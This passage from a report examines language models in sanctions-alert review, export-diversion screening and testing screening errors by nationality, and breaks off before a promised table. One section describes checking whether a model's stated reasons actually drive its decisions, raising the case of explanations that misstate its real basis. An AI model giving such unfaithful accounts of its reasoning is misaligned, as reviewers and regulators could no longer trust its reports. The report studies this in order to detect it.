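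Language models could make it practical to run a wider search, which would miss fewer listed customers. Adding embeddings found 22 more listed customers, about as many as each model wrongly cleared afterwards, but also produced 27% more alerts. If staff had to read them all, the number of innocent customers under review would rise from 135.5 to 176.6 per 1,000. With Gemma as the first reviewer, the number of innocent customers escalated stayed at 0.6 per 1,000.

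The policy rule undid most of this gain. The 22 extra customers, whom the fuzzy search had missed, had name scores below 85, so the rule treated them as different people and cleared nearly all of them. A bank that adds a better search but still uses a fuzzy score as the final test of the name may gain almost nothing.

### Letting the model ask an expert

The payment service TikTok Pay takes another approach with a system called ARIA, in which staff help the model with uncertain cases (He, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time*). The model first decides whether an applicant and a watchlist entry are the same person. It then answers a set of questions about that decision, such as what evidence supports it and what it assumes, and rates its confidence as high, moderate or low. If the rating is moderate or low, it sends an expert a specific question.

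One of the paper's invented examples compares Siti Aishah binti Hamid, born on 12 May 1985, with a listed Aishah Hamid, born in May 1985. The model generates a question for the expert about whether the missing day matters for this category of listing. The expert replies that month and year are enough, and ARIA stores the answer as a dated rule. ARIA marks any older rule requiring an exact date as superseded.

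He and colleagues tested ARIA on 11,846 real cases in order of arrival, of which 156 were true matches. GPT-4o alone found 110 of the matches and wrongly matched about 4,050 innocent applicants. When allowed 1,000 questions to experts, ARIA found 139 and wrongly matched about 2,310. With no limit, it asked 3,121 questions, roughly one for every four cases, and found 147 matches while wrongly matching about 1,390 applicants. Average handling time was 0.41 minutes per case, compared with 12 minutes for a human expert.

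The nine matches still missing are important because ARIA could refer any uncertain case to an expert. The model presumably misjudged most of the nine with high confidence, and allowing more questions doesn't help if such cases are never referred. The self-questioning also added little. A simpler method, which referred cases with low confidence scores, found 136 matches with 1,000 questions, three fewer than ARIA.

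GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones would probably do better. These results aren't directly comparable with Huyut's 2%, because ARIA used real cases and had no fixed written policy. The experts' score of 100% doesn't measure human accuracy, because their decisions evidently served as the answer key.

Stored answers keep up with changing rules, but one expert's mistake can affect every later case that resembles the first. They also make it harder to establish which policy applied at a given time. A bank that has to show a regulator why it cleared an alert in March needs to know which rules were in force that day, so it would have to keep the old versions and their dates.

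### Requiring evidence for each reason

ARIA has the model explain its evidence, but no separate program checks the explanation. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes stricter requirements for money-laundering alerts. Its system gives the model numbered evidence, such as transactions, customer details and policy passages. The model must cite these items by number and list the evidence for its decision separately from evidence that contradicts it or is missing. A program then checks that each cited item exists and that the amounts and dates in the model's answer match it. If a check fails, the model has to try again.

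A further check tests whether the model's stated reasons drive its decision. The system removes or changes a fact given in those reasons and runs the case again. For example, a model might clear Yusuf Karaman with the stated reason that he was born in 1980 and the listed man in 1962. If it still clears him after the list entry is changed to 1980, the birth date was not the real reason.

| | Model alone | With numbered evidence | With the further check |
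|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that point to a real item | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that the cited evidence supports | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Explanation changes properly when key evidence is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Suspicious alerts escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the improvement came from supplying the evidence and requiring citations. The full system escalated 75% of the suspicious alerts, compared with 71% for a conventional classifier that used links between accounts, and was more precise. The other quarter did not reach an investigator, which a bank could not accept for sanctions. The alerts were synthetic, and Torres and colleagues warn that the gains may not carry over to a real bank.

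The citation check is worth copying for sanctions alerts, where the evidence is usually a few fields, but it would not have caught the errors in Huyut's test. DeepSeek could cite both dates correctly and still call a one-day difference a conflict. That mistaken conflict may well have determined the decision. If so, changing the date would change the decision, and the explanation would pass as faithful. Catching this kind of error requires a separate program that compares the dates.

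### Dividing the decision between a rule and a model

Huyut proposes such a division. Ordinary code would compare the dates, and the model would judge only the names. The system could clear an alert on the name alone only if the model was confident and the customer's name was not a near-transliteration of the listed one. Another program would compare the model's assessments with its decision to catch contradictions like Qwen's, but nobody has tested these parts together.

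The published errors allow a rough estimate of what a date rule and a consistency check might achieve together. If the models' judgments of names stayed the same, the date rule removed every false date conflict, and the system escalated every alert with a contradiction, DeepSeek's misses would fall from 21 to 3, Qwen's from 24 to 1 and Gemma's from 17 to 11. The remaining misses would be between 0.1% and 1% of the listed customers with an alert. The consistency check would add few escalations, since at most 1.4% of any model's decisions contradicted its own assessments.

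This estimate is probably optimistic. It uses the same errors that inspired the design, and a model asked only about names may answer differently. A model that cleared a listed person because of the date might also have wrongly judged the name to be different if asked only about the name.

The condition about names is the hardest part to put into practice. A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right, as ARIA's remaining misses also suggest. If a fuzzy-matching score is used to identify near-transliterations, it will also catch the innocent customers with similar surnames, whose alerts account for most of the work the models save. A dictionary of known spellings would better separate transliterations from similar surnames, but only for names it contains. Escalating every doubtful name is safest, but may save much less work than the headline figures suggest.

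The date rule should not decide every case either. When the name is rare and the place of birth or passport number matches, a conflicting date is more likely to be a recording error than it would be for a common name. It would be sensible to let the rule clear an alert with a conflicting date only when no other strong identifier matches. This would catch some listed people whose dates were recorded wrongly, but it would also mean a few more escalations.

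A bank could also require two models to agree before it clears an alert. OpenSanctions uses a second model in a similar way when it merges records. It gives both models written instructions for each kind of list. The instructions for terrorist groups, for example, include a warning not to merge the Real IRA with the Provisional IRA. A bank could write similar notes on Turkish or Malay names. OpenSanctions gives no error rates for using two models, but the three models in Huyut's test made different kinds of mistakes, which suggests that a second model would catch some of the first one's misses. The number it would catch depends on how often both models clear the same listed person. Huyut has published all the models' outputs, so anyone can count those cases without running the models again.

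A proper test of the divided system would need new fictitious customers from a corrected generator. The test should include listed people with seriously wrong dates, list entries with only a year or no date of birth, and far fewer innocent customers who share a listed person's exact birthday. The tester should also set the acceptable miss rate as an absolute figure. If the limit were instead two percentage points above the miss rate of a rule that misses nobody, a system could pass while clearing more than one in a hundred of the listed people it reviewed.

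## Screening exports for diversion

Diversion means sending goods sold for a permitted use or buyer on to a prohibited one. An exporter can check its customer against a sanctions list correctly and still supply a prohibited buyer, because the company that places the order may not be on any list and may resell the goods. A bank clearing an alert only has to decide whether its customer is the person on the list.

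*Figures reveal likely Russia sanctions evasion hubs* (Global Trade Review) reports that European and US exports to countries in a customs union with Russia, where goods move between members with few border checks, rose by about $1 billion after the 2022 invasion. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025) found that about half of the additional EU and UK exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan in 2022–23 never appeared in those countries' import records. Evasion offset less than 10% of the sanctions' overall impact, but the substitution ratio was above 50% for many products.

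### The checks in order

In an invented example, a US instrument maker receives an order for two mass spectrometers from Orlan Lab Supply, a company in Almaty, Kazakhstan.

The maker first classifies the item. US export controls give each controlled item a classification number, or ECCN, which depends on technical details such as precision or speed. Customs codes are a separate system, designed for tariffs. Nelson explains in *Machine learning for detection of trade in strategic goods* that the two rarely correspond. Depleted uranium has its own customs code, but most controlled goods share a code with ordinary goods, so the customs code on an invoice seldom shows whether the item needs a licence.

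Customs codes help identify goods that Russia particularly wants. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, publishes a Common High Priority List that it drew up with the EU, Japan and the UK. The February 2024 version had 50 six-digit codes, with integrated circuits in the top tier. A match is a reason to examine the buyer more closely, even if the item needs no licence for export to Kazakhstan.

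Next, the maker screens every party to the sale, including the freight forwarder and the final user if that is not Orlan. It should also screen addresses, because a shell company can change its name more easily than its premises. In 2024 BIS began to list some addresses without company names, starting with eight in Hong Kong. But screening by address can also flag innocent firms, because hundreds of them can be registered at one office building.

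The maker then asks Orlan what the instruments are for and who will use them. Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls 'Loopholes' Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* points out that forms asking for this information are only reliable if the buyer is honest. The maker can still check whether the answer is plausible. BIS gives the example of a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers as an implausible order. A language model could compare Orlan's answer with the buyer's website, size and earlier orders, and list any inconsistencies.

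BIS guidance also describes warning signs. Typical ones are a buyer who declines routine installation or training, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. In a June 2022 alert, BIS and the US Treasury's financial-crime unit gave banks nearly two dozen warning signs, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Efforts to Evade Russia Export Controls Highlighted in New Report*. The Wisconsin Project's *Red Flags in Real Cases* (2023) groups such signs into six kinds, including the customer's structure, the destination, the shipping arrangements and the alleged use, and illustrates them with ten US enforcement cases.

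One important sign of diversion to Russia is a buyer founded after the invasion. OCCRP's *Kazakhstan Has Become a Pathway for the Supply of Russia's War Machine* found several cases in which Russians who already sold the devices in question set up new foreign companies that joined the supply chain. Ordinary code can check a company's age if the exporter has a reliable registration date.

Any single warning sign is weak evidence of diversion. Suppose one in 100 new buyers in a region diverts goods, and that 60% of diverters are newly founded, compared with 10% of honest buyers. A newly founded buyer then has about a 6% chance of being a diverter. A second, independent sign with the same frequencies would raise the chance to about 27%. But many signs are not independent. A company founded after the invasion cannot have bought anything before it, so a score that counts "new company" and "no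 earlier purchases" separately counts much the same fact twice.

BIS expects exporters to investigate warning signs and not to avoid learning what they mean. Software that raises flags nobody reads could therefore leave an exporter worse off, because the exporter's records would show that it had the information.

After shipment, the manufacturer can ask for proof of delivery, visit the site, and check whether service requests or software logins come from somewhere other than Almaty. The Insider reported that Kazakh companies bought laboratory equipment directly from major European manufacturers for a Russian supplier's clients. One of the companies imported $8 million worth in 2023–2024. The report is a press investigation, not an enforcement finding, but it suggests that selling directly to the buyer gives little protection unless the manufacturer also checks where the equipment is.

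Sometimes the goods stay where the buyer said they would, but someone elsewhere uses them remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule of 19 November 2026 that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The rule also extends licence requirements to shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered customers. A site visit would confirm only that the chips are in the data centre, so an exporter would also need to know who rents its computers.

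### The suspended US ownership rule

The exporter also has to know how to treat an unlisted company with a listed owner. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on certain listed companies to any company in which they own at least 50%, much as OFAC's ownership rule does for sanctions. An exporter that knew of a listed owner but could not determine the size of its stake would have had to resolve the question or obtain a licence.

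BIS suspended the rule for a year on 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. As of early December 2026, therefore, a listed company's 50% stake does not by itself bring its subsidiary under these BIS restrictions. OFAC's rule still applies where the owner is under OFAC sanctions, and any listed owner is still a good reason to ask where the goods are going.

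An exporter that signs a contract now for delivery in February could need a licence by then. It makes sense to keep collecting ownership percentages and to make the ownership rule a setting in the software. The exporter can then list the customers the rule would affect before it returns, or rerun the list if BIS changes the rule.

### Classifying goods with language models

Most public tests of AI classification use customs codes. The first six digits are international, and countries add their own. A full US code has ten digits. *ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) trained an open model on about 18,000 US customs rulings and tested it on 200 others. *HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used 632 online marketplace products that specialists had classified by hand. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer system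 on the same products.

| Test | System | Correct at six digits | Correct at ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | GPT-5-Thinking | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| ATLAS | Model trained on rulings | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| HSCodeComp | GPT-5 alone | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| HSCodeComp | Best agent, using GPT-5 and web search | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| HSCodeComp | Human experts | not given | 95.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed steps, Qwen3.6-plus | 64.2% | not tested |

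Training on rulings and searching the web helped mainly with the US-specific digits. At six digits, the trained ATLAS model beat GPT-5-Thinking by only four products out of 200. The ATLAS test may also be easier than it looks, because GPT-4o-mini was given the correct code when it wrote the product descriptions from the rulings, so some descriptions may emphasise the details that decide the answer. However, importers tend to request rulings on products that are hard to classify, which may make the test harder.

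Zhang and colleagues' system follows a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting the model choose them. It extracts the product's material, form and function, finds about 40 candidate headings and uses the tariff's legal notes to narrow them to three. It then chooses a six-digit code and quotes the notes that support it. The notes matter because the obvious heading can be wrong. For example, a self-adhesive plastic film for phone screens belongs under a heading for self-adhesive plastic sheets, but a model that classifies by material alone may put it under "other articles of plastics".

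The system disagreed with the benchmark on 226 products, which another language model and then a human expert reviewed. They found the system's answer better supported in 96 cases and the benchmark's in 34. Professionals could reasonably disagree about 83 more, and the remaining 13 had faulty descriptions or labels. Some of the benchmark's errors look clear. For example, it classified a pair of Nike running shoes under "other" footwear, although the tariff has a subheading for sports shoes that names running shoes.

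If the 96 and the 13 count as correct, the system's accuracy rises from 64.2% to 81.5%. The paper gives about 85.8%, which does not match its own counts. Even 81.5% is probably somewhat too high. The reviewers looked only at disagreements, so they could not find mistakes that the system and the benchmark shared, and the expert saw a model's assessment before deciding. When Yang and colleagues had a fourth specialist recheck a tenth of the benchmark, the specialist disagreed with only 2% of those labels. The two reviews are hard to reconcile, and the error rate of current systems at six digits remains uncertain.

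An exporter that uses the code only to check the high-priority list would miss fewer priority goods by checking the system's three best answers instead of only the first, though it would have more reviews to do. According to the benchmark's labels, the right code was among the three best answers 78.3% of the time.

There is much less evidence on how well AI assigns export-control numbers. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a trial that gave Claude Opus 4.8 a few example items and access to the regulations. It reports that the model recognised an Nvidia AI board from a picture alone and combined separate parts of the rules correctly, but also relied on hints in the questions, such as figures that exactly matched a legal threshold. The trial was too small to give an error rate. *Assisted Export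 Control Compliance*, from the US national laboratory PNNL, describes a tool that proposes possible numbers for a specialist to review, but it gives no error rates either.

IAPS argues that a model must be as reliable as a licensing officer to save any work, because checking an answer takes as much effort as classifying the item. That holds if the officer has to check every answer fully. A model could still be useful for rechecking items that staff have classified as uncontrolled. Staff would reopen only the cases where the model's classification differs from theirs, and even an imperfect model could catch some mistakes. This would improve safety more than it would save labour.

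In 2025, Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues tested language models on a related task, deciding whether UK research projects needed export-control review. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening* compares the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 with a compliance officer's. With a prompt that followed a university's decision steps, GPT-4o had 86% accuracy, 77.8% precision and 87.5% recall. Llama 3.3 had higher recall, at 93.75%, but lower precision.

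These percentages appear to correspond to 43 projects, of which 16 were controlled. GPT-4o therefore missed two controlled projects and Llama missed one, a difference too small to rank them. A program that always answered "not controlled" would have been right 63% of the time. The researchers also refined the prompt after studying errors on the same projects, so accuracy on new ones may be lower. Both models are now old.

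### Looking for diversion in trade data

Economists find diversion by comparing one country's recorded exports with another's recorded imports. In a December 2024 paper, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found that goods went missing in transit 30% to 50% more often in product groups under EU sanctions. After new limits in early 2023 on sending dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) through Russia, missing trade in these goods fell somewhat relative to other goods. Scheckenhofer et al. (2025) estimated that after the war began, the probability of re-exporting military goods to Russia was 8 percentage points higher for Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan than for neutral countries.

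An exporter can use such figures to identify which combinations of product and country deserve attention, but not to judge whether Orlan is honest, because many buyers are genuine even on a suspicious route.

In 2020, Nelson proposed a method for screening individual shipments. Customs authorities would collect records of past shipments whose exporters had declared a particular export-control number, find the customs codes those exporters used, and add ordinary shipments under the same codes. A classifier would then learn to distinguish the declared shipments from the ordinary ones by quantity, weight, value, customs code and destination. Controlled goods are rare (only 2.7% of US exports by value were licensed in 2018), so the method rebalances the two groups before training.

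The classifier would learn what controlled goods look like when exporters declare them, so it should be best at finding firms that did not realise they needed a licence. A smuggler who falsifies the weight and value would be harder to find. Nelson also suggests ignoring customs codes that account for less than, say, 10% of the declared shipments, but a smuggler could use those codes to avoid detection. In an illustration with made-up shares for a high-strength steel, this cutoff removes 12% of the known shipments before classification.

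Other methods look for unusual shipments without using any known cases. *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) applied several such methods to 100,000 trade records and flagged 1,288 shipments as a high priority for customs, based on signs such as unusual prices per kilogram and vague descriptions. *Scrutinizing Shipment Records To Thwart Illegal Timber Trade* (2022) takes a similar approach to timber because reliable labelled data is lacking. A flag in either study means only that a shipment is unusual, so precision and recall can't be calculated from the number of flags or how unusual the flagged shipments are.

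None of these studies measures how many confirmed diversions its method would catch, and there appears to be no established public benchmark for detecting diversion. The most direct attempt to apply machine learning to the problem may be *Red Flags at the Border*, a 2026 working paper from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development cited in *Watching Trade from Space* (2026). Vendors that advertise an accuracy rate for diversion detection should have to explain where their confirmed cases came from.

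### How poor labels distort accuracy

Investigators confirm few diversions, and companies usually record all the others as legitimate sales. In an invented example, exporters make 100,000 shipments, of which 200 are diverted. Investigators confirm 20 of these, mostly on routes they already watch. Tool A checks for a broad range of signs of diversion, while Tool B has learned mainly to recognise those routes.

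| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments flagged | 1,000 | 300 |
| Confirmed diversions among them | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| All diversions among them | 120 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| Measured recall | 90% | 95% |
| True recall | 60% | 15% |
| Measured precision | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| True precision | 12% | 10% |

Tool B is worse than Tool A on both measures, but it looks better on both in the measured figures, which are all the exporter can see. It actually finds a quarter as many diversions as Tool A. If the vendor retrains Tool A on these records, 102 of its correct flags will count as mistakes, and the tool will learn to stop raising them.

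Diversion routes also change. Bjørtvedt (2025), of the consultancy Corisk, concluded that closing a gap in Belarus led to longer evasion routes. Edwin Lyman, a physicist quoted in Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation*, likewise said that people who know about machine learning for spotting nuclear smuggling can change their behaviour to disguise the signals. A test on last year's cases may therefore overstate how well a tool will do next year. A better approach is to train the tool on earlier cases and test it on later ones, and to leave some routes out of the training data to see whether it can find diversion on them.

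Random follow-up would produce better labels. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 shipments contain high-priority goods and account for 150 of the diversions. If exporters reliably trace a random 500 of those 5,000, they can expect to find about 15 diversions. Tracing a random 500 from all 100,000 would find about one. Fifteen cases give only a rough estimate of recall, but the sample isn't skewed toward shipments that already looked suspicious.

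### Cadence and a university under another name

In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a US maker of chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty to export-control offences and pay more than $140 million. According to the US Justice Department, the customer was China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university. BIS had put the university on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations, in February 2015 because it believed the university's supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions.

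Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under the name Central South CAD Center. A few months after the listing, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use that name in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters. Staff in China hid the customer's identity from Cadence's export compliance staff.

Fuzzy matching would not have connected the two English names, because they share no distinctive word. A better language model would not have helped much either, given only the customer's English name. But if Cadence had searched its sales records and correspondence for the university's Chinese name, it could have found messages that used both names for one customer. An ordinary text search would have been enough, although a language model could also have found indirect references.

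If delivery, installation or support records contained an address on the university's campus, a program could also have compared it with the university's known addresses and raised an alert regardless of the customer name. This works only if the records come from people outside the sales team, such as engineers and shippers, because sales staff who conceal a buyer can also enter a false address.

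Software could not have made the sales staff honest, and a check of the stated use would have relied on their answers. Cadence's best opportunity to search its records came when the organisation was listed. After a listing, an exporter can search several years of orders, emails and service visits for the organisation's addresses and for its name in every relevant script. It can then hold further shipments to any customer the search finds until someone outside the sales team has established who that customer is.

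## Testing whether errors fall on particular nationalities

A low overall error rate can hide a high one for a small group. If a bank wrongly flags 1% of its customers and one in twenty has an Arabic name, the rate could be 10% for that group and about 0.5% for everyone else. Exporters can make the same mistake when screening foreign buyers, but most public evidence comes from finance.

### Three sources of unequal treatment

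The law itself sometimes singles out a country. The Dutch central bank, DNB, said in 2024 that money-laundering law requires banks to treat customers differently according to risk. Banks must ask more questions of customers who send money to countries the European Commission has designated as high-risk. Some sanctions also depend on nationality. In April 2022 the Dutch bank ING asked Russian and Belarusian customers with more than €100,000 to prove they had a valid residence permit, saying sanctions required it, according to NL Times' *ING accused of discrimination for verification checks on Russian, Belarusian clients* (2022). Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services, handled a dispute over a Russian customer's blocked account in *Uitspraak 2025 0565* (2025).

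Name-matching software can also work worse on some names than on others, as it did on Arabic-origin names with Turkish spellings in Huyut's test. The names on the list matter too. Law professor van Praag (2024) points out in *Sanctiecontroles* that the EU list includes names like Amir Abdullah and Saleh Mohammed, but none like Klaas Bakker or Piet Jansen. Even a flawless name matcher would therefore raise more false alerts about people called Saleh Mohammed than about people called Piet Jansen.

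Finally, a classifier or language model can react directly to a name or nationality. It might rate an Iranian customer as riskier than a Dutch one with an otherwise identical file, even though no rule requires it to.

The remedies differ, so a bank needs to know which problem it has. It must follow a legal rule, but it can put the rule in ordinary code and check that the rest of the system adds nothing to it. Poor matching requires a better search or more data about each person. A model whose output depends on nationality itself may need retraining or replacing.

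### What one threshold does to two groups

The groups that get more false alerts at a low matching threshold often also have more missed matches at a high one, because names that are common on sanctions lists also tend to have many spellings in Latin letters. In the invented example below, this is true of group A but not of group B.

| | Innocent customers flagged | Listed customers missed |
|---|---|---|
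| Group A, threshold 80 | 6% | 10% |
| Group B, threshold 80 | 1% | 1% |
| Group A, threshold 90 | 2% | 30% |
| Group B, threshold 90 | 0.2% | 4% |

Raising the threshold from 80 to 90 narrows the gap in false alerts from 5 percentage points to 1.8, but widens the gap in missed matches from 9 points to 26. Using 90 for group A and 80 for group B would bring the false alert rates close together, at 2% and 1%, but the bank would miss 30% of listed people in group A and only 1% in group B. To lower both of group A's error rates, the bank needs information that separates people better, such as dates of birth or a dictionary of spellings.

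A bank that reports only how often it flags each group can also make its figures look fairer by missing more listed people.

### Flagged on a name alone

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ran a credit check, and the report from the credit bureau TransUnion marked his name as a possible match with OFAC's list. The dealer refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her name.

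TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files had the same kind of mark. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that only 1,853 of them could claim damages for the inaccurate marks, because TransUnion had not sent the others' reports to outside businesses. Justice Thomas noted in his dissent that TransUnion could not confirm that a single alert it had sold was accurate.

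Checking dates of birth would have cleared nearly all of the 8,185 innocent people. Given the one-in-18,000 chance of a shared birth date worked out earlier, the expected number who share a birth date with the list entry they resemble is less than one.

The case concerned the accuracy of credit files, not discrimination, and the judgment does not give the origins of the 8,185 people. The case therefore shows how inaccurate name-only comparison can be, but not whether the errors fall more on some nationalities than others.

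A Dutch case addressed the inequality directly. In September 2022, Jalal Et-Talabi transferred €100 of his own money to his account at ING. The transfer related to a loan to his brother, Abdelhamid, whom he mentioned in the description, according to NL Times' *Customers sue ING Bank, allege racial profiling in anti-terror screening*. ING blocked the payment and asked for the brother's full name, address and date of birth, and did the same with a later transfer. ING also blocked several payments by another customer, Anne Busser-Mohamed, because their descriptions contained her husband's name.

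The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights upheld both complaints on 25 July 2024. The relatives' names partly matched names on EU lists (Human Rights Board, *ING discriminates against two customers by blocking and verifying payments*, 2024). The Institute found no direct discrimination, since ING did not select customers by origin. But because most listed people have names that do not sound Dutch, the method affected people of foreign origin much more often. Dutch law treats this as indirect discrimination unless the bank can justify it.

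The Institute accepted that screening had a legitimate purpose and helped to achieve it, even though, as van Praag notes, ING had no figures on how many payments it had blocked correctly. ING lost because it could not show that the benefit outweighed the harm to innocent customers. Its failure to explain the blocks also counted against it. The ruling is not binding, but the Institute reports that 80% of organisations act after such a finding. In February 2023, a single member of the Institute had reached the opposite conclusion in a similar case.

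Much of this harm had little to do with the quality of the matching. Et-Talabi was sending money to himself, and his brother was not a party to the payment. Van Praag doubts that checking descriptions achieves anything, since someone evading sanctions is unlikely to write the listed person's name there. ING also asked Busser-Mohamed for the same details several times, although its policy was to ask once. A bank that stores the answer can clear later payments that mention the same relative without asking again, and can recheck the relative's details whenever the list changes.

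### Comparing error rates by group

Complaints are a poor measure of unequal treatment. *Tegengaan van discriminatie door banken* (2026), a study of five banks by the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM), found that discrimination is often indirect and hard to detect. Because the people most affected seldom complain and there are few objective measures, a bank has to test its own system.

A firm can begin by calculating the rates of false alerts and missed matches for each name origin and script. For false alerts, it can count how many innocent customers in each group the system flags. It needs roughly 770 customers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false alert rates of 3% and 1%. To measure missed matches, the firm has to plant test cases. If the system finds all 100 planted customers with Vietnamese names, the true miss rate for such names could still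 be as high as about 3%.

Most banks don't record ethnic origin, so they have to sort real customers by name, place of birth or the script their name was originally written in. Names are only a rough guide, because a customer called Mohammed may come from a family that has lived in Britain for generations. This is less of a problem for planted cases, because the testers choose the names and backgrounds.

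The bank should record the rates after each step to see where a gap arises. Suppose the screen flags 6% of innocent customers in group A and 1% in group B, and a language model then escalates one in ten alerts from each group. The gap comes from the screen, so replacing the model would not remove it. If the screen flags both groups equally but the model escalates alerts from group A twice as often, the bank should examine the model.

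It also helps to count people as well as payments, because groups with equal payment figures can be affected differently. Two groups could each have 1% of their payments blocked, but the blocks might fall at random in one group and on the same few people every month in the other. Those people could never send money to a relative without answering questions.

### Changing only the name

Error rates alone do not show why a system makes more errors for one nationality than another. Customers from one country may have newer accounts or send more money abroad. A paired test removes such differences. The tester copies a customer's file, changes only the name or nationality, and runs both versions through the system.

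Suppose a bank tests 1,000 files, each in two versions, one with an Arabic name and one with a Dutch name. The system escalates both versions of 100 files and neither version of 820. It escalates only the Arabic-named version of 60 files and only the Dutch-named version of 20. If the name made no difference, these last 80 files would divide about evenly, and chance alone would very rarely produce a split of 60 to 20. Using the Arabic name instead of the Dutch one raises the escalation rate from 12% to 16%.

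Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester should also run some identical files twice. Otherwise, random changes in the answers can look like reactions to the name.

If the Arabic name resembles a list entry and the Dutch name does not, the test measures the name matcher rather than the model that reviews alerts. To test that model, the tester should choose pairs in which both names are about equally common and equally close to the relevant list entries. When changing nationality, the tester should separate out cases where the law requires a different answer, such as a Russian customer who holds more than €100,000 at an EU bank.

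Removing the nationality field does not guarantee equal treatment, because a name can reveal much the same information. Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025), in *Obscured but Not Erased*, replaced nationality labels with typical first names in a set of questions about stereotypes. One question is whether an Indian or an Iraqi family's home is hard to sell because it smells, and the text doesn't contain the answer. On questions like this, GPT-4o made 68% as many errors with names as with nationality labels, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini made 76% as many. Both models are old, the questions weren't about banking, and some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to origin. But the result is a good reason to change names as well as nationality labels in a paired test.

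### Direct and indirect effects

A test that changes only the country in a file misses part of the country's influence, because people in different countries use their accounts differently and a model can flag them for that behaviour. In *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026) separate this indirect influence from the direct influence of the country itself.

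Let Y(a, b) be the share of transactions that the model would flag if every sender had country a on file but behaved like a customer from country b. Then, for countries A and B:

- total effect = Y(A, A) − Y(B, B)
- direct effect = Y(A, B) − Y(B, B)
- indirect effect = Y(A, A) − Y(A, B)

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total. For example, suppose the model flags 3.0% of group A and 1.0% of group B, and would flag 2.2% of group A if it behaved like group B. The total effect is the gap of 2.0 percentage points. The direct effect is the 1.2 points (60% of the gap) that would remain if the groups behaved identically, and the indirect effect is the other 0.8 points.

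These are estimates for the same set of customers under different assumptions. The flag rates in a bank's monthly report cannot simply replace them, because the real groups may differ in other ways. The estimates can also depend on the order of the steps. If the model would flag 1.5% of group B when those customers behaved like group A, a calculation that changed behaviour first would put the indirect effect at 0.5 percentage points and the direct effect at 1.5.

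Multerer and colleagues applied the method to IBM's simulated data on about five million transactions, of which roughly 0.1% were money laundering. The data did not include countries, so the researchers assigned them from bank names and currencies. Their measure of behaviour combined the number and total value of an account's transactions. They tested one model based on decision trees and two graph networks (GIN and PNA), which also use the pattern of payments between accounts.

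The table shows how adding country and behaviour changed each model's accuracy. The effects compare 21 other countries with the United States, as percentages of the model's flag rate when every sender is American. A direct effect of +100% would mean that the country label alone doubles the rate.

| Model | F1 before and after | Median direct effect | Range of direct effects | Median indirect effect |
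|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.15 to 0.19 | −1% | −53% to +43% | +51% |
| GIN network | 0.20 to 0.42 | −14% | −79% to +590% | −14% |
| PNA network | 0.56 to 0.58 | +9% | −14% to +46% | −15% |

The decision trees flagged other countries more often mainly because of behaviour. GIN gained the most accuracy from the new information and also relied most heavily on the country label. Its median direct effect is small, but its effect for Saudi Arabia is very large. For France, a direct effect of +171% and an indirect effect of −141% leave a total of only +29%, so testing the total alone would miss most of the label's effect.

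These results don't apply to the real countries. In the simulation, 0.45% of transactions labelled Saudi were laundering, several times the average, and GIN evidently learned this artifact of the data. Real records can contain similar artifacts, for example if investigators have examined one country's customers more closely than others.

PNA was the most accurate of the three models, and its direct effects were much smaller than GIN's, although the label alone still raised its flag rate by 46% for one country. Multerer and colleagues interpret GIN's results as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. That fits GIN, but a study of only three models cannot show that a bank must accept unfairness to get accuracy.

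The method may also understate how much a model relies on country. The researchers derived each transaction's country from its bank and currency, which the models also received. Changing the country label left the bank and currency unchanged, so a model that inferred the country from them would appear not to use it.

Multerer and colleagues generally treat direct effects as unacceptable and indirect ones as possibly acceptable, but one indirect effect they describe seems unfair. International students often have new accounts and payments from abroad, and standard guidance treats both as warning signs. The legal terms also differ from theirs. In the ING case, the name matcher never used the customers' origin, but the Institute found indirect discrimination because it affected them disproportionately.

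### Models that take a name as a sign of foreignness

In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on the work of US mortgage officers. In one experiment, they added a deposit to an applicant's bank statement and varied only the sender's name. They then asked the models which deposits, if any, "could be of foreign origin". The table shows how often the models included the added deposit when the sender was a person.

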